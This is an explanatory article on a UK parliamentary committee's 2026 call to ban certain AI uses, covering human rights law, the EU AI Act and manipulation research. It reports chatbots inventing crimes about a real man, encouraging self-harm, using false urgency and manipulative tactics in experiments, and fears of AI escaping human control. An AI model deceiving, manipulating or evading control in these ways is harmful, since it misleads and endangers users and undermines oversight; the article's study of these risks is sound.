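# The AI uses that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants banned

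## The committee, human rights law and the EU AI Act in outline

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law banning some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) outright. Its candidates for a ban were AI that influences people through stimuli they do not consciously perceive, AI that infers emotions, inappropriate profiling, inappropriate use of biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face template) and very powerful systems that could escape human control. UK law has no list of banned AI uses, but the European Union has had one since 2024, in its AI Act. The committee wants these uses banned because it considers them "incompatible with human rights", a phrase with a fairly exact meaning in UK law.

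### The committee and its inquiry

Select committees are small groups of parliamentarians who investigate a subject, question witnesses and publish recommendations. Most belong to one House, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from the elected House of Commons and six from the unelected House of Lords. It runs inquiries and checks every government Bill for compatibility with human rights, according to its page *Human Rights (Joint Committee)*.

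A committee's report has no legal force, so it cannot change the law, take a product off the market or compel a minister to introduce a Bill. It does put evidence on the public record, and by convention the government is expected to reply within two months, though no court will enforce this. In this case, that deadline passed on 14 November 2026 without a reply. What happens next depends largely on whether a suitable Bill comes along. Lord Alton of Liverpool, in *Making 2026 a year for human rights*, written while he chaired the committee, described the year's Bills as chances to act on its findings. One of his examples was the Hillsborough Law, a proposed duty of candour on public officials that the committee had unanimously called for in 2024.

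The AI inquiry opened on 25 July 2025 to find out how far existing law and regulation were enough to protect human rights. Written evidence closed on 5 September. The committee received over 70 submissions and held ten oral sessions. UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists the witnesses in early 2026, who included Google, Meta, Microsoft, the communications regulator Ofcom, the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI designs. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, was the specialist adviser.

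Lord Alton chaired the hearings, including the session on 25 February 2026 when the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also chaired the meeting on 9 September when the ten members present agreed the report's text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was chair by the time the report was published on 14 September. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, an article for the trade site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) counted 233 paragraphs and 59 numbered findings in the report, made up of 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations to the government.

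### The Convention and the Human Rights Act

Most of the rights in question come from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU, so Brexit did not change the UK's membership. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against member states.

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on most of these rights in UK courts. Under section 6, it is unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. The victim can sue, and the court can order a remedy, including damages. Courts must also read legislation compatibly with the rights as far as they can. If an Act of Parliament cannot be read that way, no UK court can strike it down, but the higher courts may issue a "declaration of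 incompatibility", which leaves the Act in force and lets Parliament decide whether to change it.

For AI, the important limit is the term "public authority". It covers government departments, police forces, councils and courts, and also private bodies when they perform public functions. A company that runs a prison under contract is therefore bound in how it treats prisoners, but a company that sells risk-scoring software to the prison service generally is not, and neither is a shop that points an emotion-reading camera at its customers. The Convention still affects such firms indirectly. The Strasbourg court has long held that states must protect people's private lives from private parties as well as officials, and UK judges have developed privacy law with that in mind. But a claim against such a firm has to rely on some other body of law, such as data protection.

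The committee's central complaint, set out in its press summary *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), is that the UK laws which could apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with a system's users rather than its designers. The government has been more content with the present position. In a written answer of 9 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, and cited the Human Rights Act.

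Six Convention rights matter for the proposed bans, and the state has more room to limit some than others.

| Right | Article | When the state may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Private life | 8 | For a listed aim, such as preventing crime, if the limit has a legal basis and is proportionate |
| Thought, conscience and religion | 9 | Never, as regards holding a thought or belief; on conditions, as regards acting on a religion or belief |
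| Expression | 10 | On conditions like those in Article 8 |
| Assembly and association | 11 | On conditions like those in Article 8 |
| Effective remedy | 13 | The article has no list of permitted limits |
| Non-discrimination | 14 | Different treatment needs an objective and reasonable justification |

Lawyers call the rights to private life, expression and assembly "qualified rights" because the articles that protect them set out the terms on which a state may interfere. Article 14 forbids discrimination only in matters that fall within the scope of another Convention right. The Human Rights Act omits Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. Ministers argued in 1998 that the Act was itself the remedy. That argument is weaker for AI, because a claimant has to know that something happened, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used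 in a way that affects them. The committee made effective remedy one of its three main concerns, together with equality and privacy.

In November 2026, Lord Wood of Anfield confirmed for the government, in the UK Parliament written answer *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), that it remains committed to the Convention. He also pointed to a declaration that the member states agreed in Chișinău in May 2026. It is meant to "reset and clarify" the approach to Article 8 and the Article 3 ban on torture and inhuman treatment in migration and deportation cases. Most of the argument about profiling and biometrics also rests on Article 8, but the declaration concerns a different use of that article.

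### Proportionality, and what "incompatible" adds to "risky"

When someone complains that a public authority has breached a qualified right, the court asks a series of questions, and the authority has to justify itself. The UK Supreme Court set out the usual form of the last four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in 2013. One example would be a complaint about a government department that runs benefit claimants' records through software to pick out likely fraud.

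1. Interference. Does the measure touch the right at all? Combing through a person's records in order to score them does engage private life.
2. Legal basis. Is there a clear and public rule behind the measure, so that people can foresee how officials will use it and officials cannot use it as they please?
3. Aim. Is the objective legitimate, and important enough to justify limiting a right? Preventing fraud would normally pass.
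4. Rational connection. Does the measure help to achieve the aim? Software that flagged people more or less at random would fail here, however worthy the aim.
5. Less intrusive means. Could the department have caught about as much fraud with less intrusion, for instance by checking fewer records?
6. Fair balance. Given how much the measure contributes to the aim, is that worth its cost to the people it affects?

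An interference that fails on any point after the first is unlawful. But judges allow public bodies some latitude on these points, usually more on national security and social policy than on intimate matters.

The test applies to a particular measure, so the same fraud software might pass in one department, with good data and a human who really reviews each flag, and fail in another. A use of AI described as risky has some probability of causing harm, but safeguards may reduce that probability enough to justify the use. Calling a use incompatible with human rights means that it fails the test. Saying this about a whole class of uses, as a ban does, comes close to saying that no safeguard would make any of them pass. The committee bases its scheme on this difference. Incompatible uses would be prohibited practices, which the law forbids whatever precautions are taken. Systems that pose a high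 risk to human rights would need prior approval before anyone could supply or use them.

There are a few ways to justify such a strong claim. One is to show that the practice violates a right that allows no balancing, such as the freedom to hold one's own thoughts. Another is to show that the technology does not do what its sellers promise, since a tool that does not work has no rational connection to any aim. Otherwise, one has to argue that the intrusion is so deep that no realistic benefit could outweigh it, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

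Parliament may legislate by category, even though courts apply the human rights test case by case. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court upheld, by nine votes to eight, the UK's general ban on political advertising on television and radio, even though the ban applied to a campaign group whose own advertisement might have been harmless. The court accepted that a legislature can choose a general rule when individual exceptions would be hard to police. So Parliament could defend a ban on an AI practice without proving that every instance of it breaches someone's rights. But that defence would rest on practicality, which falls short of showing that the practice is "incompatible with human rights".

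### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits practices whose risk EU legislators judged unacceptable. High-risk systems, including many used by employers, schools, police forces and border agencies, are lawful if they meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The great majority of AI falls into none of these groups, and the Act adds little or nothing for it. General-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have separate rules. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets Article 5. They do not bind the courts, but they are the fullest official account of what the bans cover. They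 also show how narrow a ban can become in the drafting. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, notes that the guidelines list four conditions for the ban on manipulative techniques, all of which must be met, and then analyse a fifth.

The Act is not UK law, although British firms that sell AI systems in the EU must obey it. Northern Ireland may become a partial exception, because the EU has proposed applying the Act there to a limited extent under the Windsor Framework, the region's post-Brexit arrangement. That would need the UK's agreement, and Narayan wrote in March 2026, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government was assessing the proposal. The committee, as quoted by Rijo, treats the Act as "a useful point of departure" for the duties of care it wants to place on companies, but Sobel said at publication that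 no country's present approach to AI is fit for purpose.

### The Framework Convention

The committee wants its proposed AI Bill to give full effect to a second Council of Europe treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed it for the UK that day, the Law Gazette reported. The treaty requires states to keep AI systems consistent with human rights from design to retirement, and to give people ways to complain and obtain redress.

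Its clause on bans is Article 16(4). In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, each state that joins "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The committee's own ground for prohibition has almost the same wording. But the article only requires states to assess the need. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which is the drafters' commentary, says that each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them or take a milder measure. It advises states to keep bans for unacceptable risks, to ask first whether anything could mitigate the risk, to consult the public, and to review a ban so that they can lift it if safeguards improve. This is a looser idea of incompatibility than the one above, because it includes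 uses that are too dangerous now but could be justified with better safeguards.

The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Public authorities and their contractors must follow its rules in full. For the rest of the private sector, a state can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe commentary. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The UK made no declaration when it signed, so it would have to choose when ratifying.

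The UK has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it is not yet bound by it. As of October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed twenty states and the EU as signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify, nearly two years after Mahmood signed the treaty. Ratification alone would not ban any AI use, because treaties do not change UK law until Parliament legislates. Parliament can also legislate before ratification, and Article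 22 of the treaty allows states to protect people more widely than the text requires.

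## What the committee asked to have banned, and why

The committee wants an AI Bill to prohibit "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", as Rijo quotes from its report. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. The committee also wants the Bill to prohibit the "development and provision of very powerful AI systems" that "risk causing widespread and very serious harm", because the risks to human rights are so serious. Its examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The harms it describes include "the capacity to evade effective human control". The precise list of banned practices would follow a public consultation.

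### The wording

In the committee's list, the word "inappropriate" applies to profiling and biometric data but not to subliminal techniques or emotional inference. Read literally, the list would make any use of AI to infer emotions illegal, while profiling would be illegal only when it was inappropriate. The committee could hardly have asked for a ban on all profiling or all biometrics, since banks profile loan applicants every day and millions of people unlock their phones with their faces. But a company or a court cannot apply "inappropriate" until somebody says which uses it covers, so the scope of this part of the ban depends on the consultation.

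The wording also affects who would break the law. For subliminal techniques, emotional inference, profiling and biometrics, the committee would ban use, so the ban would mainly apply to deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. For very powerful systems it would ban development and provision, so a developer could break the law before anyone had used the system. This fits the committee's complaint that UK law puts too much responsibility on users and too little on designers. By the same reasoning, it is harder to see why a company should remain free to build and sell an emotion-reading product as long as someone else uses it. A Bill could cover supply as well as use, but the committee did not draft clauses and left that decision to whoever does.

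### How firm the list is

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more cautious on its news page than in its report about which uses to ban. It said just as bluntly that some uses "should be prohibited outright because they are incompatible with human rights". But it listed subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data only as "potential areas for action", and it did not mention banning emotional inference or very powerful AI.

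Those omissions may not mean much, since the page is a short summary for the press and the text that the members agreed is the report's. Still, a ban on superintelligence is the most newsworthy part of the recommendation, so it is an odd item to cut for space. The cautious phrase "potential areas for action" also suits a list that the committee expects to change.

Accounts of the consultation differ on how much it would decide. The committee's news page describes it as a consultation on "the detail of what is prohibited", which suggests that the categories are settled and only their boundaries are open. In Rijo's account, the consultation would produce the list itself, so categories could presumably be dropped or added. In both accounts, the public would not be asked whether to have bans at all, as the committee is firm that the law should prohibit some uses of AI outright. The five categories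 are its candidates, and nobody has yet drawn the boundaries of any of them.

The committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to update. That makes sense for safety duties that have to keep up with the technology. But people need to know in advance exactly what a ban makes illegal, so Parliament would probably have to define each prohibited practice in the Act itself.

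Ten of the twelve members were present when the committee agreed the text, and Rijo's description of the meeting mentions no dissent. This is weaker evidence of support than ten votes for each ban would be, since a member can let a paragraph through without much liking it. The chair, Alex Sobel, clearly supports the most ambitious item. He has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, against the development of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, pointed out that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

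### The committee's reasons

In the summary of its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights argues for regulating AI in general and concludes that the law should ban "the most dangerous uses". It starts with the problem that it is often unclear why an AI system produced a particular result, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one and to hold anyone responsible. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist who presents a BBC podcast on AI, gave an example in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). For as long as he has been a doctor, the machines that trace a patient's heartbeat have also interpreted the trace. The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis, and medical training takes so long partly because doctors have to learn the limits of such equipment. Fong did not know how to apportion responsibility when the doctor cannot find out how the software reached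 its answer.

People also often do not know that an organisation is using AI on them. In the second panel that afternoon, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told members about Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). A computer-generated score helped to determine who was offered a liver. Carlo said that no human oversaw the score and patients could not appeal. Meredith and her family learned of the tool through their own research. They also found that her youth weighed so heavily against her that no change in her other data would have led to an offer.

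Scale and speed make such mistakes worse. A flawed system repeats its error for everyone whose data it processes, and it can get through far more files in a day than an official with poor judgment. Carlo recalled the algorithm that graded A-levels, the main school-leaving exams in England, in 2020. It gave around 40% of students lower grades than they expected, and the results were partly related to where they lived, so disadvantaged students suffered unfairly. She described this as automated decision-making rather than AI, though she considers the two very close. It still illustrates the committee's point, because the harm came from applying one formula to a whole year group at once.

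The committee also argues that the harm falls more heavily on people who already face discrimination. It cites the profiling of prisoners, which disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK explained to members how this happens in predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. If the police have stopped and arrested some groups more than others, their records show more crime among those groups. A system that learns from those records will send officers back to the same groups, and the new stops will be added to the records.

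Remedies tend to come too late, if at all, and UK regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those they consider unacceptable. Fong described a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. His home town was correct and his children's ages were roughly right, but the crimes were invented. The company offered little response when he complained, so he took legal action. Norway applies the EU's data protection rules, so the case suggests that having a law does not guarantee a quick remedy.

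Finally, the committee found that UK law has no prohibitions equivalent to those it proposes, even though public bodies already use AI to look for benefit fraud, predict crime and identify people in public in real time. Equality or data protection law may well make a particular system illegal, but the person who objects has to show what is wrong with that system. A prohibited practice would be illegal no matter who did it or how carefully.

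### Whether these reasons support a ban

Most of this argument supports strict regulation better than it supports bans. If people do not know about a system or cannot understand it, the obvious answer is to tell them, and the committee does propose a duty to state when AI is in use and to explain fully what it is for. Sarah Meredith's case is very serious, but few people would want to outlaw software that helps doctors allocate livers. A fairer score, a doctor's review and an appeal would deal with most of what went wrong. Scale and speed are reasons to check a system before its release, and would justify a ban only if the system could never pass the check.

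UK law has no such prohibitions, so the committee is asking for something new. That absence is not enough to justify a ban either, because legislators could introduce licensing or heavier fines instead.

The committee's examples do not match its list of proposed bans very well. Its summary gives four: deepfake sexualised images of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and face scanning in public places. The prisoner and worker examples come under profiling, and face scanning comes under biometric data. None of the four involves subliminal techniques or emotional inference, the uses that the list does not qualify with the word "inappropriate".

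Sexualised deepfakes do not obviously belong to any category on the list. This is surprising because tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs the charity Glitch, gave members a stronger legal argument against them than anyone could easily make against profiling. She said that this abuse violates the Convention's Article 3 ban on torture and degrading treatment, as well as the right to private life. Article 3 allows no balancing against other aims, so if she is right, no safeguard or benefit could make the practice acceptable. The committee may have preferred to leave deepfakes to the criminal law, since sharing such images is already an offence. Her main complaint was that victims have few affordable ways to get redress afterwards.

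The general case supports a ban only if safeguards cannot fix the problem, and the committee heard some evidence that they cannot. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, told members about systems that try to infer people's emotions, attention or truthfulness from their bodies. He considered these systems a problem whether or not they are accurate. An inaccurate reading could get someone treated as a liar, while an accurate one exposes something the person had not chosen to reveal. If he is right, making the systems more accurate only replaces one harm with another. This is the right kind of argument for a ban, but a supporter still has to show that the intrusion outweighs the benefit in every use, including those where the person has agreed to it.

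Ruiz Diaz made a similar argument about predictive policing. The usual safeguard against a biased system is better data, but here the better data would have to come from fairer policing, and he doubted that the technical remedies available elsewhere would be enough. He said the problem would remain unless the police changed their practice and so generated new data. This supports a moratorium that Parliament could one day lift more than it supports a permanent ban.

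The argument for banning very powerful AI is that its harm may be impossible to undo. A regulator can withdraw a bad hiring tool and a court can compensate the people it rejected, but if a system has escaped human control, there may be nobody who can withdraw it. Here the committee's worry about late remedies does support prohibition, provided that the danger is real enough and that the law can identify the dangerous systems before anyone builds them.

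Ruiz Diaz also raised Amnesty's practical concern that the UK could become a "dumping ground" for technologies that nearby jurisdictions have banned. A company that can no longer sell its emotion-reading product for offices in France has good reason to try Britain. This is a good argument for monitoring what neighbouring countries ban, but the argument only holds for practices that deserve a ban. A British regulator with the power to refuse approval could also keep such products out.

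### Prior approval and due diligence

The committee would require prior approval for other systems "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights", rather than banning them. It says low-risk uses, such as shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks, would need only light rules.

Under this kind of regime, Birtwistle said, companies in fields such as medicine must make a case that a product is safe before they can put it on the market. Regulators can withdraw the product and penalise companies that break the rules. AI developers in the UK mostly don't have to make such a case. They can choose whether to let the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine their models, and the institute has no statutory power to require it.

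Besides one-off approval, the committee wants everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a high-risk system to have a continuing duty of due diligence, which would vary with the organisation's role and the gravity of the risk. This addresses a problem that Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, a member of the committee, raised with the witnesses. People in the field had told her informally that nobody could apportion responsibility for AI, because one party writes an algorithm, another adapts it and a third buys it. She had replied that the car industry was not so different, since the owners of Ford may know nothing about engines but still profit from the cars and are responsible for them.

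Birtwistle said that any business can now buy software off the shelf to sift job applications, often built on a large language model. For such software, graded duties might require the company that trained the model to test it for bias in general and share the results. The vendor would test how well the software ranks real CVs, and the employer would check what happens to the people it rejects. Having a manager click "approve" on each rejection would not be enough, at least if the rest of the law follows the committee's view that the mere presence of a human in an automated decision does not amount to meaningful human involvement.

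Banning a use of AI differs from requiring a regulator's prior approval mainly in who decides, and when. With a ban, Parliament decides once for everybody, so companies know where they stand before they invest. With prior approval, a regulator decides case by case, on evidence from a company that has already spent the money. A regulator that always refused to approve emotion inference would still produce much the same result as a ban, and a ban with generous exceptions would work much like an approval scheme.

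That makes the quality of the regulator important, and witnesses had doubts about it. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, said that the existing sector regulators lack the skills to regulate AI. Birtwistle added that they are short of resources and under pressure from ministers to support economic growth, in some cases by legal duty. Carlo also criticised the government's attitude, calling it "very optimistic and commercial-focused", according to Computer Weekly. A regulator in that position might approve uses it ought to refuse. The committee proposes a new independent AI body with statutory powers, but until that body has proved itself, there is a case for banning the worst uses rather than leaving it to decide on them. However, a ban also stops any harmless or beneficial version of the practice, and Parliament is slow to correct its mistakes.

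### What the witnesses wanted

Ruiz Diaz came closest to asking for bans when he complained that other places were drawing red lines while the UK was not. Other campaigners put more weight on the lack of any rules. Privacy International (2025), a charity that campaigns against surveillance, wrote in its submission that in more than thirty years it had never seen a technology deployed in the UK with "this level of abandon". It accused the government of missing chances over nearly a decade to create legal bases for the use of AI tools. A legal basis would permit such uses on conditions, so this criticism is first an argument for regulation. The charity has since joined other organisations in writing to the Prime Minister about the government's failure to act, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

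Birtwistle strongly criticised emotion-reading systems and said that Network Rail and Transport for London had piloted them. But when the chair asked where the UK could look for good practice, he praised the EU's risk categories, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency duties and special rules for the most powerful models, and did not mention its bans. His other example was the pre-market safety case, which is much closer to the committee's approval tier.

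Some of the evidence gave reasons not to hurry, or not to ban particular uses on the list. Kiden repeated the engineering professor Missy Cummings's remark that it is sometimes good to be second, and suggested that the UK could wait and see how others fare. Fong wanted the UK to explore the question carefully but urgently, which Lord Alton, then the chair, took to mean that being second might not be an option.

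Fong thought the "spectre" of AGI was a distraction. In his view, the technology is distinctive because it can pass convincingly as another person and persuade people of things that are not always helpful, whether or not there is any mind behind it. The committee also worries about this sort of manipulation, but a ban on subliminal techniques might not cover it, because people can read the words a chatbot uses to persuade them. Lord Alton took the danger of very powerful AI more seriously. He opened another of the committee's sessions with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans, who evolve too slowly to compete. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, was among the witnesses that day.

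The consultancy Handley Gill raised a different doubt, writing to the committee that the immediate challenge was the practical ability or willingness to enforce the law the UK already has. This applies especially to bans. A ban on emotion inference will do little for a shop's customers if no inspector checks what the shop's cameras do. It is easier to prove that a firm is running a banned type of system than to prove that its use of a permitted one was disproportionate, but someone still has to inspect the system.

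*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since published, on 18 November, addresses the most powerful AI systems without listing uses to forbid. In it, MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, such as the lack of a legal right for the state to examine models, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. None of the ten is the lack of a ban on particular uses. The MPs' main concern was the safety of the most capable models, which partly explains the difference, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants its most sweeping prohibition in this same area. The business committee's alternatives include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause it.

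## Subliminal techniques

The committee wants to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques, such as flashing a word on a screen too briefly to read. Neither the summary of its report nor its press page gives a specific reason for this ban. The committee complains more generally that people often do not know when AI affects them, which applies to hidden influence but does not show which kinds the law should forbid.

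The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act used the same phrase as the committee, "subliminal techniques", without adding any wider term. While the Act was still a draft, Mougenot, Deterding and You, design researchers at Imperial College London, noted that critics thought the term too narrow to cover the practices it was aimed at. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final Act includes both. Of these three kinds of technique, the committee's list names only the subliminal, a scope that EU legislators found insufficient.

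### Four kinds of influence

Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to sell laptops. While the page loads, it could flash a brand's logo for a few hundredths of a second, too fast for the customer to notice, which is subliminal in the strict sense. The chatbot could also detect that the customer is a student who is nervous about exams, and keep mentioning what happens to students whose computers fail. This is hidden manipulation, because the customer reads every word but may not realise that the shop is exploiting that fear. If the chatbot falsely said that the price would go up in ten minutes, that would be deception. An accurate comparison of the laptop's price and battery life with those of its rivals is ordinary persuasion.

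*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case, in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. The line between persuasion and manipulation is not always clear, because a true statement about failed exams can also exploit a student's anxiety.

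Sometimes only the motive is hidden. In the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants could read the whole conversation, but the researchers did not tell them about the chatbots' incentives until the end.

The AI Act does not define "subliminal". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* first use the word in its strict sense, for flashed images, sounds masked by other sounds, and touches too faint to notice. But they also use it for techniques that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Their examples include drawing users' attention to one thing so that they miss another, and distorting their sense of time. Most hidden manipulation is also subliminal in this wider sense, and perhaps a social media feed is too, since few of its users could explain how it affects them. The wording on the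 committee's list fits either sense.

### Article 5(1)(a), element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if other conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The size of the fines is one of the Commission's reasons for reading the bans narrowly.

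The false deadline on the laptop makes a good test. Say the laptop costs £900 and the customer buys it in a hurry.

Supply or use is easy to show because the shop uses the chatbot and another company supplied it. The ban applies to each of them within its own responsibilities.

The technique is probably deceptive, even if no human planned it. The European Commission accepts that a system can learn deceptive techniques in training because they improve its performance, as false deadlines might improve sales. However, the shop could argue that the chatbot made the deadline up by accident. Language models sometimes invent facts, and under the Commission's guidelines such errors may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider warned users about them and built in safeguards.

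To establish distortion of behaviour, the authority would need to show only that the technique was likely to make people buy when they otherwise would not, by substantially reducing their ability to make an informed choice. It would not have to prove that this customer changed their mind. The authority would normally consider an average member of the group the chatbot addresses, but it could consider one person instead if the chatbot tailored its message to them. The shop's best reply is that the customer had come for that laptop and would have bought it anyway.

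The ban most likely does not cover this case because the harm is too minor. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. A customer who can return a £900 laptop within two weeks has only been inconvenienced. If the chatbot had instead sold the customer a fraudulent investment that wiped out their savings, the harm would probably be significant and the ban could apply.

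With self-harm, the difficulty moves to the other end of the test. Suppose that a lonely man talks every night to a companion chatbot, which comes to agree with him that hurting himself would bring relief. The European Commission says that systems which encourage self-harm reach the threshold of significant harm. But it is less obvious that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, since it may only have agreed with him, as chatbots tend to. An app that builds emotional dependence through human-like cues is one of the Commission's own examples of psychological harm, so a design of that kind would strengthen the case. The provider would reply that any manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions, or that his distress came from events in his life it could not have foreseen. The last point would be hard to sustain for an app sold to lonely people. (A neighbouring ban,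 Article 5(1)(b), covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, but ordinary loneliness does not count.)

In an example from the European Commission, a well-being chatbot pushes users into strenuous exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack. The provider wanted to make people healthier, but the ban still applies if the provider could reasonably have expected some users to follow the advice and took no suitable precautions.

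A system can use techniques that are subliminal in the strict sense and still be lawful. The guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. They also allow subliminal language teaching if the learner knows about it and freely agrees.

### What the experiments found

James Vicary, an American market researcher, did much to make the idea of subliminal influence famous. In 1957 he announced that he had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a New Jersey cinema by flashing messages during films. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything.

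Psychologists have since found real effects, but mostly small and brief ones. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reported that flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it if they were already thirsty. There is less support for longer-term effects. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave 237 people self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and put the wrong labels on half of the tapes. The messages had improved neither after weeks of listening, but many listeners believed they had improved in whichever one was on the label.

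AI might make such stimuli stronger by adjusting them to each person and watching the response. This worry is reasonable for headsets that read brain activity, which the Commission's guidelines discuss. But the large recent experiments on AI influence studied text that people can read.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human persuader. AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

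Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

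In another experiment, AI also influenced behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, a 12.9-point shift in opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points.

None of this is subliminal in the strict sense, because the participants saw every claim. Much of what persuaded them was the volume of argument, which was more than a human could type. That could count as subliminal on the Commission's wider reading, since people may not know that volume sways them, but the same reading could also cover a very thorough leaflet. The false claims raise a problem of deception, which the committee's list does not mention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier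 study involving the institute, also found that packing conversations with information mattered more than tailoring them to the individual, which fits poorly with the popular picture of AI that finds each person's secret weakness.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

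In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. For supplements, however, the openly manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences. So manipulation sometimes works, but counting manipulative phrases does not reliably show how much damage a chatbot does. If a regulator banned systems for their tactics alone, the ban might cover some that change few minds while leaving out more persuasive ones.

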